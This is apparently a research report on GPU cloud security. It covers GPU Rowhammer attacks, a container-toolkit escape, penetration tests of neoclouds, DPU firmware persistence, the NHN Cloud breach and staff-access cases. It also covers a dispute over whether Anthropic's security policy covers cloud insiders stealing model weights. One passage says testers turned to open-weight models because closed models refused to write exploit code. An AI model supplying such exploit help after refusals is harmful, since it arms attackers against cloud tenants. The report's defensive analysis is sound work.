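The team ran this attack on a card it owned, with no other customer on the server. The attack started from a user account without administrator rights, which is roughly the position of a tenant in a container on a shared host. A tenant with a whole GPU in its own virtual machine runs the driver inside that machine, so the attack would presumably give the tenant root only on a system it already controls.

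The two papers tested other cards as well, including several that are common in data centres.

| GPU | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Many flips with error correction off; not tested with it on |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Many flips; root access even with error correction on |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips with the weaker GPUHammer method |
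| H100, B100 | HBM3 or HBM3e | Not tested |

The clean results are encouraging, but they cover only the access patterns that the researchers tried, and the GPUThor tests covered only one gigabyte of memory per card. The H100's memory chips have built-in error correction, which Lin and colleagues expect to make attacks harder but not impossible. They also explain that an attack on another tenant's data requires both tenants' data to share a memory bank, which hardware partitioning (MIG) and confidential mode prevent.

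OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarises the advice that NVIDIA issued in response to GPUThor. Operators should combine error correction with IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A new driver alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA earns more from data-centre products, but the test results support its recommendation to use them. However, a tenant may be unable to follow the advice. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 GPUs in the GPUThor tests were rented from a cloud company that gave customers no way to switch on error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code, so future attackers may not have to work out the method themselves.

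### The container toolkit flaw

A container needs software on the host to use a GPU. On most GPU servers this software is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs a small program with full privileges on the host each time a container starts. In 2025 the security company Wiz found that this program accepted some settings from the container it was preparing, so a customer could supply a container whose settings made the program run the customer's own code with root access to the host.

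Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0 out of 10) that lets an attacker escape from a container to the host. The attacker only needs permission to run their own container, which many GPU services sell, and doesn't need rare skill or an internet connection to the host. From the host, the attacker could read or change the data and models of every other customer on the machine. Wiz had reported a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before.

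NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit contains the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, includes an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw. CISA made that assessment within days of the bulletin, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

Wiz concludes that hosting companies should separate customers with at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than rely on containers alone. Wiz sells cloud security software and benefits from alarm about such flaws, but NVIDIA's guidance, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

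### How SemiAnalysis tested live clouds

Laboratory attacks show that isolation between tenants can fail. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, looked at whether hosting companies had set it up at all. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests run from April to July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 companies. The companies supplied the clusters for the firm's next round of ratings and knew that SemiAnalysis was using them.

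The testers worked mostly from a customer's position. They compared the installed software with the minimum safe versions in manufacturers' security bulletins and looked for configuration errors. They also interviewed the companies and their customers about parts of the design that a customer can't see. They used only publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old. When they needed working attack code to convince a company, they wrote it by hand or with AI models, mainly open-weight ones because the leading closed models often refused.

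The simplest fault was outdated software. At several companies, the container toolkit flaw could still be exploited at least nine months after NVIDIA had fixed it, and the testers got root outside their container. They were then inside a virtual machine and did not try to break out of it, so this second barrier may well have protected other tenants. The article's summary also mentions escapes from virtual machines, but the article describes only container escapes in detail. Only a handful of the companies tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

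Large companies had lapses too. SemiAnalysis rates Microsoft's Azure highly, but both Azure environments it tested ran an NVIDIA driver below the minimum safe version. An outdated driver is much less serious than the faults that follow.

### Faults that crossed from one tenant to another

One neocloud ran a single Kubernetes control plane for several tenants and gave each what looked like a private cluster. It used vCluster for this, in a way that the product's documentation advises against. The testers could see the names of other tenants' projects and details of the physical servers. They then found that much of the software was more than two years out of date, that the network did not properly block traffic between tenants, and that the management program on every server was reachable from the internet.

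Each of these errors might have been tolerable alone, but together they offered three possible ways into other tenants' systems. The testers turned one of these into an attack in an afternoon. They tested it only against a second account that the neocloud had set up for them, and managed to run their own code there. The neocloud fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its instructions.

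Another tenant on that cluster was a company selling access to language models, including through the marketplace OpenRouter. If the CV-screening company had bought its scoring from that tenant as managed inference, another customer of the neocloud might have been able to read the CVs or change the scores, even though the CV-screening company had never heard of the neocloud. A contract between the CV-screening company and its supplier would not have prevented this.

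At another company, the fault was in the monitoring system. The testers' dashboard showed one of their own clusters and, by mistake, someone else's machine. The company corrected the display, but the access key behind it could still retrieve logs and measurements for every tenant, including banks, telephone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. These included how busy each GPU was, how much space each directory used, the names of projects and the number of requests to each model. Nanos and colleagues don't report finding prompts or model weights there, but an attacker could still use the data to decide which tenants to attack and how. The company patched the fault within a week of hearing about it.

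The testers also found faults in InfiniBand networks, the fast private networks that connect GPU servers. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys, and servers can communicate only if they share a partition. But Oracle, which runs such networks in its own cloud, explains that every device also belongs to a default partition, and that a hosting company has to add its own controls against tenants with root access. At one neocloud, the testers could access the default partition. They ran a standard query, which returned 532 host names and endpoints, including those of other customers, and went no further. This test appears to date from November 2025, before the main round, and the neocloud said it had corrected its keys by the end of that year.

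At a second neocloud, the testers could see 80 machines on the network but couldn't get their own four to communicate, so the faulty settings had broken both the isolation and the service. The neocloud blamed the rush to get the cluster ready for testing. It also confirmed that one of its own keys gave root access to every server in the cluster without a password. This is as much a problem of staff access as of tenant isolation, because any employee or intruder who copied the key could log in to all the servers.

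The last kind of fault involved DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. In an early check of only a few companies, the testers found at least one server from which a tenant could reach the card's processor. A tenant who controlled the card could tamper with the network rules meant to contain that tenant. The testers do not report changing anything on the card.

Nanos and colleagues state that they notified every company and either received written confirmation of each fix or verified it themselves. No company exceeded SemiAnalysis's 90-day deadline. When a company was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told its customers, prospective customers and investors about the faults. A single tenant the size of the CV-screening company could not apply that pressure.

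### How far the findings generalise

According to its title, most neoclouds are bad at security, but the article doesn't report how many of the 25 companies had each fault. Its worst findings come from a few companies, and each may come from only one. The testers also did not choose the companies at random. A neocloud that submits a cluster for a public rating probably expects to do well, which would make the sample better than average. But a cluster assembled in a hurry for a reviewer may be worse than the ones that paying customers use.

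SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests in the subject. It sells research on the industry, and the article promotes its free checking tool and coming ratings. SemiAnalysis (2025) advertised those ratings by noting that its highest-rated neoclouds had since booked nearly $400 billion of future business. The companies take the ratings seriously too, and CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* promotes the company's top grade. A firm in this position gains attention from dramatic findings but may hesitate to embarrass the companies whose cooperation it needs.

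The article does not name the companies with the worst faults. This is defensible, since the aim was to get the faults fixed, but it means that outsiders can't confirm the findings with those companies and buyers can't use the article to avoid them. Even so, the account is specific enough to be credible. It gives software versions, network settings and the tools used, and it includes a correction to the date of a test, which one neocloud's marketing team had obtained.

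The tests are good evidence that some live GPU clouds had serious faults in 2026 and that a competent customer could find them with public information. They can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. They go further than a typical SOC 2 audit, in which the auditor doesn't try to break into another tenant's account.

### Fly.io's attempt to share GPUs safely

The small public cloud Fly.io normally isolates customers by running each container in its own small virtual machine. It wanted to offer GPUs the same way. According to its article *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025), the plan "terrified our security team", because a GPU runs whatever code the customer chooses, moves large amounts of data directly in and out of memory, and may exchange data with other GPUs.

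Fly.io put its GPUs in separate servers so that GPU customers would not share a machine with anyone else. Those servers stood idle much more than the company's ordinary ones. Fly.io also paid two outside firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large security assessments of the design.

NVIDIA had recommended a standard Kubernetes cluster, in which customers share one Linux kernel, as a faster route. Fly.io rejected this and spent months trying to make NVIDIA's drivers split GPUs between virtual machines on the hypervisor it had chosen. It failed, and could offer customers only whole GPUs. In the talk *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, Braun (2025), the company's security director, likewise describes NVIDIA's existing methods of GPU virtualisation as unsuitable for Fly.io's purpose. The larger clouds have more engineers and sometimes their own chips, so they may not face the same choice.

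According to an AI-written summary of the talk, Braun described finding NVLink cables that data-centre technicians had fitted without authorisation. If the summary is accurate, technicians with no login had changed which GPUs could exchange data, and no one could have detected the change from the hypervisor's settings alone.

Fly.io stopped offering GPUs after 31 July 2026, according to a company email that a customer quotes in the forum thread *GPU migration*. It did so mainly because most developers wanted access to a language model and had no use for their own GPU. Security had an indirect effect, because it slowed the project down. A competitor that accepted a shared kernel could have launched sooner and charged less, and its customers would have had trouble telling the difference.

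### What a dedicated server fixes

The usual advice to a worried tenant is to rent a whole server. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI laboratories rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access to the laboratories' systems. The CV-screening company already has a server to itself. The table shows how having a whole server affects each fault.

| Fault | With a dedicated server |
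|---|---|
| Neighbour flips bits in shared GPU memory | Removed |
| Neighbour escapes from a container or virtual machine on the same server | Removed |
| Tenants share a Kubernetes control plane | Remains, unless the control plane is dedicated too |
| One key opens every tenant's monitoring data | Remains |
| Network partitions are open to other tenants | Remains |
| One staff key gives root on every server | Remains, unless the tenant runs the operating system and removes the key |
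| Network card keeps a previous tenant's software | Remains |

A dedicated server removes the faults that depend on two customers using one machine at the same time. The other faults involve equipment that connects many machines or passes from one customer to the next. Red Hat similarly says that giving each tenant its own GPUs does not help if the scheduler then combines GPUs from networks that the operator meant to keep separate.

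The network card is the most difficult case because bare metal can make the problem worse. A DPU, a network card with its own processor, keeps its firmware and operating system in its own storage. When a tenant leaves, a neocloud may wipe the server's drives and reinstall the server's operating system without changing the card's software. In the card's default mode, which NVIDIA calls "host-trusted", anyone with root on the server can access the card's processor and install a complete new system on it. NVIDIA assumed that the server's administrator would work for the operator, but on a bare-metal cloud the tenant is the administrator.

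Suppose a bare-metal customer installs spying software on the card and ends the contract. The neocloud reinstalls the server and rents it to the CV-screening company, possibly as a virtual machine. The company shares the server with no one, but its traffic passes through a card that the previous customer altered, and that card may be able to read the server's memory. Encrypted connections and a confidential virtual machine should protect the CVs. SemiAnalysis found that this path was open and explained, from the way the card works, why changes would survive the reinstallation. It did not carry out the attack, and its article cites no public case of one.

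Hosting companies can prevent this by switching the card to its "zero-trust" mode, which closes the path from the server, and by reinstalling the card's software between customers. A bare-metal tenant can check from its own operating system whether the path is open. Even if it is closed, an earlier tenant may have used it while it was open, so the current tenant also needs the hosting company's record that it reinstalled the card's software before handing over the server.

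## Breaches and staff access in operating clouds

In late 2026, attackers put malware on a hypervisor in a GPU cloud belonging to NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest hosting companies. The affected site is the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 200 institutions and commercial clients use it. The site has strict rules for visitors, but these did not protect it against attackers who came in through software. The Asia Business Daily's *Processing 500,000 Laptops per Second* describes a tour on which the reporter signed two security pledges and covered both phone cameras with stickers.

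### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud disclosed the breach on its website on 6 December. The attacker got into a container through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver, according to *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Herald Business. The company also found signs that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* refers to malicious code on "some hypervisors", so more than one may have been compromised. The timeline below also draws on ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer.

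| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | NVIDIA publishes five serious driver flaws; any link to the breach is unknown |
| 29 November, about 5:25 a.m. | First known intrusion attempt |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms the breach |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice |
| 7 December | NHN Cloud is notifying affected customers individually and has confirmed no leak of personal data |
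| 9 December | Korean media report a leak of about 6.06 million people's data at a customer, NHN Payco |

On 7 December NHN Cloud was still working out when the attackers had succeeded, so it is unclear how long the malware was there before the company found it. It is also unclear when the company first noticed something wrong, so customers can't tell whether the week between the first attempt and the public notice was due to slow detection or slow disclosure.

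NHN Cloud has not explained how the attackers got from the container to the hypervisor. KBY Technologies suggests, as its own interpretation, that the driver flaw itself could have given them access because the driver runs with high privilege. NHN Cloud responded by disabling the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoking privileges that it believed had leaked, so the attackers may instead have reached the hypervisor with an administrator's credentials, as a member of staff would. If so, the company would need to limit what each credential can do as well as patch the driver.

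The driver flaw has not been identified either. If it was one of the five that NVIDIA published in September, the hosting company had about two months to install the update. A two-month delay would be shorter than those SemiAnalysis found at several neoclouds, but still long enough for an attacker to exploit the flaw. If the flaw was previously unknown, even a hosting company that patched promptly would have been exposed.

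NHN Cloud asked customers to search their network logs from 29 November onwards for two IP addresses. It offered to help analyse the results and opened a channel for compensation claims. KBY Technologies warns that a match would not prove data theft, and that a customer who finds no match could still have been affected, since the attackers may have used other addresses. Customers' logs would also not show anything that malware on the hypervisor sent directly from the host.

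If the CV-screening company received such a notice, it would have to assume that the intruders had its keys, and replace those keys. It could check its model against a clean copy kept elsewhere and rescore a sample of CVs, but these checks could easily miss a single score altered in memory. Confidential virtual machines are designed for this situation, but it isn't known whether any affected customer used them.

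Reports of the damage soon changed. Faisal wrote on 7 December that NHN Cloud had said the content of services on affected customers' servers was exposed. Other summaries of the notice don't mention this, and it may be a loose translation. On 8 December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, gave the company's position as "no data stolen", which is a stronger claim than that no leak had been confirmed.

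The next morning, the news agency News1 reported that data on about 6.06 million members had leaked from NHN Payco, a payments company that uses NHN Cloud (한, 2026, *GPU 뚫리면 고객사 서버까지…AI데이터센터 해킹 통로 곳곳에*). *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026) attributes the leak to the breach. The reports don't establish how the data got out or whether NHN Payco's servers ran on a compromised hypervisor. NHN Payco and NHN Cloud belong to the same corporate group, so NHN Payco may have had closer links to NHN Cloud's systems than an ordinary tenant would.

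한 quotes Hong Jun-ho, a professor of security engineering at Sungshin Women's University, who warns that a breach in a lower layer or a shared management system can affect customers' services above it. He recommends monitoring for abnormal GPU use, changes to administrators' privileges and unauthorised computing jobs. He wants operators to keep audit records for each layer so that investigators can quickly establish the cause and the extent of the damage. He also asks the government to check whether its security certification for clouds adequately covers the threats to AI data centres.

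### Keys held by NVIDIA Brev

A company can expose its customers' machines without running the hypervisor beneath them. Developers use the NVIDIA Brev platform to rent and set up GPU machines, including those owned by other cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity on the platform from 4 to 20 October 2026. The intruders may have obtained information stored there, including SSH keys that Brev had set up. An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a remote machine without a password.

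NVIDIA replaced the affected keys, installed new ones on customers' machines, and told customers it had found no evidence of improper use. But some of the best evidence would be on those machines, where an intruder with full rights could have edited the logs. Someone who used a key in October could also have added another key, which would still work after NVIDIA replaced the original. A cautious customer would look for unfamiliar keys and accounts, or rebuild the machine from a clean image.

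Confidential computing gives little protection against a stolen login, because anyone who uses the login is inside the guest. The attestation report could still look correct, since it reflects the guest's software at start-up.

Suppose the CV-screening company had rented its server through a platform like this. Its risk assessment might include the neocloud, the landlord and NVIDIA as the GPU's maker, but not NVIDIA as a company that can log in to the machine. The neocloud's SOC 2 report would not help, because the platform would be the company's supplier, not the neocloud's. The company would have to find out separately who holds keys to its virtual machine and who can install new ones. If it did not need the platform's access after set-up, it could remove the platform's key.

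### Microsoft's digital escorts

A hosting company's approved procedures can also give staff risky access. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the department restricted who could handle its sensitive data, the engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands.

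Many escorts knew much less about the systems than the engineers did, and one told ProPublica they couldn't really tell whether an instruction was malicious. Such an escort can record a command but can't judge what it will do. Similarly, a guard who accompanies the landlord's technician may stop them from leaving with a drive, but probably won't recognise an interposer fitted to tap the memory.

ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department described escorted access without mentioning that some of the engineers were in China. It did not report that any of the engineers had stolen data or sabotaged a system, and its reporting was not about GPU workloads.

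Microsoft said within days of the first article that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department had ended the practice. He also ordered an outside audit of the programme and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had introduced anything harmful. Congress then banned such access from China in the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025. The CV-screening company could not expect a response like that from its neocloud, but it can ask where the people with access are and whether anyone supervising them understands the work.

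### Documented misuse by staff

People have misused a hosting company's access to its customers, though the best-known documented cases do not involve GPUs. In 2010 Google dismissed a reliability engineer for looking into users' private accounts, including those of teenagers he knew. These were consumer accounts, but his job gave him the kind of access that cloud administrators have.

In December 2025, American prosecutors charged twin brothers who had worked at Opexus, a company that hosts software for US federal agencies. According to the indictment, one of them deleted about 96 databases of government information shortly after the company fired them both, and asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. Both had served prison sentences for earlier computer crimes, which also raises doubts about how the company vetted its staff.

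Outsiders have used staff access too. In 2012 intruders used a customer-service login at the American hosting company Linode to take over eight customers' virtual machines, and stole tens of thousands of bitcoins. The customers' passwords gave no protection, because the support system could override them.

Two other cases involved current or former engineers at cloud companies, but not this kind of misuse. A former AWS engineer stole data on more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, but she had left AWS years earlier and got in through the bank's badly configured firewall. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. His case is more closely related to GPU clouds because some of the files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, but the secrets belonged to Google, not its customers.

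None of these cases is known to involve a cloud employee reading or changing a customer's GPU workload. They still show that the threat is real, because the motives that lead an administrator to delete a customer's databases or open a user's account could also lead one to copy a model.

### What the incident record can show

In most of these cases, somebody noticed the effects of the misuse. The Google engineer told some of his victims what he had seen, Linode's customers lost their bitcoins, and the agencies' databases disappeared. But copying a model's weights or a folder of CVs leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. Google had every reason to protect its own secrets, yet it took a long time to catch Ding, who copied files for about a year.

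A case reaches the public record only if someone detects the misuse, works out who was responsible, and reports or publishes it. A hosting company may be required to tell only a regulator, and it has commercial reasons to disclose no more than that. The tenant usually lacks the records to document the case itself. The number of reported incidents is therefore a lower bound on the number that occur.

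Reports can also be late and incomplete. South Korea's science ministry planned to fine the streaming company Tving for missing the 24-hour legal deadline for reporting a breach, and a member of parliament pointed out that the leak was larger than first known (서, 2026, *과기정통부 "티빙 지연신고 과태료 계획"…IITP 해킹엔 "매우 송구*). Tving is not a cloud company, but NHN Cloud's customers had a similar experience when a notice that had confirmed no leak was followed by news of one at NHN Payco.

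A short list of known cases is weak evidence that cloud staff rarely steal customers' models. Suppose staff secretly copied models ten times in a year. If each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that none did would be only 0.1%. An empty record is therefore reassuring only if thefts are likely to become public. The 5% and 50% figures are invented, and nobody outside the hosting companies has the data to choose between them.

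If staff at the large clouds often sold customers' data or used it for extortion, more cases would probably have surfaced through criminal trials, ransom demands or stolen files offered for sale. The record of known cases is much less informative about secret copying for a competitor or a government. It is also short for neoclouds, many of which have rented out GPUs on a large scale for only a few years.

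The CV-screening company could slightly improve its chances of detecting a theft by adding a few invented applicants to its stored CVs, each with an email address that appears nowhere else, and watching for messages to those addresses. A message would strongly suggest that someone had taken the CVs, though the thief might be an outsider or one of the company's own employees. This method would not catch a thief who never contacted the applicants, and it would not reveal theft of the model.

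## The dispute over whether cloud staff are Anthropic's insiders

A theft by cloud staff may never be discovered, so a company has to decide in advance whether to defend against them. Few companies publish that decision, but Anthropic did in its safety policy, which listed the kinds of attacker its security had to withstand and the kinds it did not have to. In November 2025 a public argument began over which group included the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since all three companies host Anthropic's Claude models or had agreed to.

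A powerful AI model is not automatically a high-risk system under the AI Act, which classifies systems by their use and has separate rules for the most capable models. Anthropic's promise was voluntary and covered only the theft of model weights, so it would not protect CVs that a customer sends to Claude. But the promise was public, so the two sides could argue over its exact wording, whereas a company selling CV screening would normally keep its risk assessment private.

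### The promise and its footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It sets levels of protection that get stricter as models become more dangerous. At ASL-3, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company activated ASL-3 the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The policy lists the attackers that are "in scope" for ASL-3, meaning those that Anthropic's security must withstand. They include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". The policy excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks from unknown flaws. A party that is out of scope can still appear in a risk assessment as someone the company has to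 trust.

A footnote to "internal employees" divides insiders into two kinds. A "basic" insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and excluded sophisticated ones. The definitions do not specify who employs the insider.

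The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It wrote in the changelog that the main danger at this level is large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the model does not change the risk much.

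### Habryka's argument

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) appeared on LessWrong, the online forum Oliver Habryka runs, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. Habryka starts from Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which has no stated exception for teams at the companies that host the model. Claude is available in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so its weights must be in many of their data centres.

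If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine, then work on the hardware undisturbed. Habryka doubts that Anthropic has cameras in the buildings or access records that the hosting company couldn't falsify. He thinks a competent team with that much physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. If he is right, Anthropic would be breaking its promise even if nobody ever tried to steal them.

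The first steps of this argument rest on public information, but the technical step is weaker. Habryka cites the design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential computing, and says most of its measures are not standard practice in data centres. That may be true, but the guide doesn't show what Amazon or Google has installed on the machines that run Claude.

He also considers whether the exclusion for about ten well-resourced groups might cover the cloud companies. He rejects this, partly because a team with physical access would not need a new attack exploiting unknown flaws. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, whatever method it uses, and Google employs a well-known team that finds such flaws. Anthropic could have used this clause in its defense, but its staff relied on the insider footnote instead.

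Habryka wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He did not accuse Anthropic of recklessness, and he was unsure whether strong security at the company would be good for the world.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the hosting companies could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered in a brief email that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

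Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. If Anthropic's standard excludes cloud executives, applying it everywhere would still leave them out.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also replied that the amendment put the scenario out of scope. He considered people with authorised access a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. A company also has its own motives to keep the group small and vet its members. For models at this level, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and did not think that theft by a cloud company added much to that risk.

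Karnofsky's last point is a reasonable argument for making a narrower promise. But it does little to clarify what Anthropic had already promised, because the published list includes corporate espionage teams as well as terrorists.

### How many people the definition takes in

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider would include 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

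Habryka and Karnofsky counted different groups. Habryka applied the footnote's wording, "access to systems that process model weights", which could include anyone who can log in to the right server or perhaps open its case. Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights themselves. He then acknowledged that he had associated the term with that meaning, and that even after asking around he was "not sure" why the footnote was worded differently.

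Habryka replied that this clarification made his original complaint relevant again. Most data-centre managers presumably have no permission to access Claude's weights, so under Karnofsky's definition they are not sophisticated insiders and the exclusion does not apply to them.

| Who counts as a "sophisticated insider" | Anthropic engineer who can request access to weights | Cloud administrator with a login to the host | Cloud executive with no login |
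|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | Excluded | Covered by the promise | Covered by the promise |
| Anyone with access to the systems | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Covered, unless authorised | Covered, unless authorised |

Only the middle reading clearly excludes an ordinary cloud administrator. It follows the footnote's definition most literally, but it also excludes the most people. That weakens Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, which was that few employees could steal the model.

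The executive is hard to classify under the middle reading because the policy's exclusion includes people who "can request" access. An executive may have no login but could order somebody to create one. If such an order counts as a request, the exclusion reaches quite far up the company. If it doesn't, the theft Habryka described would involve an executive whom the promise covers and an administrator whom it excludes.

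### What the wording supports

Several details favour Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and the changelog explains the exclusion by referring to employees. The policy also separately requires Anthropic to document how its models in "third-party environments" will meet the ASL-3 criteria, even where a partner has different safeguards. If Anthropic counted a partner's staff as insiders, it would probably have said so in the footnote or in this requirement.

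Where the policy excludes state programmes, it gives "insider compromise" as an example of how a state might target Anthropic. Its entry for corporate espionage teams has no similar qualification. This could mean that the promise covers a company that bribes or instructs an insider, though the footnote seems to exclude the insider who does the work. The policy doesn't explain how to resolve this overlap. The same problem arises with ordinary crime because, as another commenter on the post pointed out, criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

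Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on putting the standard into practice, has evidence for both sides. It lists attacks on cloud infrastructure companies among supply-chain threats, separately from employees who exceed their access. It also describes a system that grants Anthropic employees temporary access to the weights if they give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval. This looks like the "time-limited access" in the footnote, and suggests that the drafters had their own colleagues in mind.

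But the same report requires hosting partners to have "insider threat protections" and approval controls for model deployments. Those insiders presumably include the partner's own staff, so Karnofsky's broader use of the word is not far-fetched. The requirement also means that Anthropic expected the hosting company to control these people, whether or not the promise covers them.

Karnofsky also cited the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which counts anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources as an insider. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair workers. The definition supports him on the general meaning of the word, but it is less clear whether it covers a technician whose badge comes from Amazon and who has never dealt with Anthropic.

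The policy itself recommends the RAND Corporation's 2024 report on securing model weights. RAND groups insider threats with cybercrime syndicates in the third of its five categories of attacker, and lists disgruntled employees and industrial espionage organisations as separate examples. A commenter on Habryka's post searched the report for "insider" and quoted its phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." means the term could cover other people, but the commenter found that nearly every passage on insider threats mentioned only employees. RAND's usage gives Habryka some support but does not rule out Karnofsky's reading.

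The commenter's quotation also shows that reducing insider threats is a key goal of RAND's third security level. Anthropic's ASL-3 has the same number but excludes the insiders with the most access, so the two levels aren't equivalent.

Habryka also reported that 5 to 15 people he had talked to, and several chatbots, agreed with him. That is some evidence of how readers understand the text, though he chose the people and wrote the questions. He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would side with him, which seems about right.

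Under the policy, where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and aims to clarify the text in the next update. This may settle whether Anthropic complied with its own rules, but it doesn't help an outsider who relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A company selling CV screening could avoid this problem by identifying people in its risk assessment by their employer and access. For example, "administrators at our hosting company who can log in to the host" is much less ambiguous than "insiders". The company should list executives who could order such access separately, because a control that stops one dishonest administrator may not stop an executive's order.

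### Whether being near the server is enough

Even on Habryka's reading of the promise, Anthropic breaks it only if the hosting companies could get the weights. Habryka wrote that cloud executives could more or less walk up to the machines. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines, but had no authorised access to the weights, would find the weights hard to steal, though he was not confident of this.

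A commenter objected that physical proximity to a server is not the same as access to its data. The commenter's example was AWS's Nitro System, supported by an NCC Group review that did not cover physical security. Nitro is a good answer to the claim that anyone in the building can read a server's memory. But the attacker in Habryka's argument is the hosting company, acting on its executives' orders. A control that the company can change is a much weaker defence against the company than against a single employee.

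Habryka accepted that nobody could simply walk up and take the weights, but maintained that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could extract them. The TEE.fail attack makes this plausible, but nobody has shown publicly that it works on the machines that run Claude, some of which use Amazon's or Google's own AI chips.

Anthropic says it limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit would let Anthropic detect a thief before the copy was complete. Anthropic aims to reach limits that low, and called its first version preliminary. The control is promising against an outsider, or an administrator who has to send the file over the network. However, a hosting company that owns the network could route the data around the limit, and a technician could copy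 the weights to a drive without using the network.

The claim that Anthropic broke its promise is therefore unproven. Clinton had good security reasons for not describing each partner's defences, but without that information outsiders can't confirm that the weights were safe from the hosting companies either.

### How likely such a theft is

Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of the theft. He gave about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Karnofsky doubted that such teams existed and did not expect executives to approve a theft unless AI became far more capable.

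In an exchange on Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak called the idea absurd, saying that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best AI model, and stealing Claude's weights made that outcome ten percentage points more likely. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value on average. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the theft would pay unless exposure cost the company more than 30% of its value.

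These numbers are invented, and they leave out the executives' own risk. Hodak noted that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send them to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller reward. The Volkswagen case shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, but it doesn't establish whether 6% is too high or too low.

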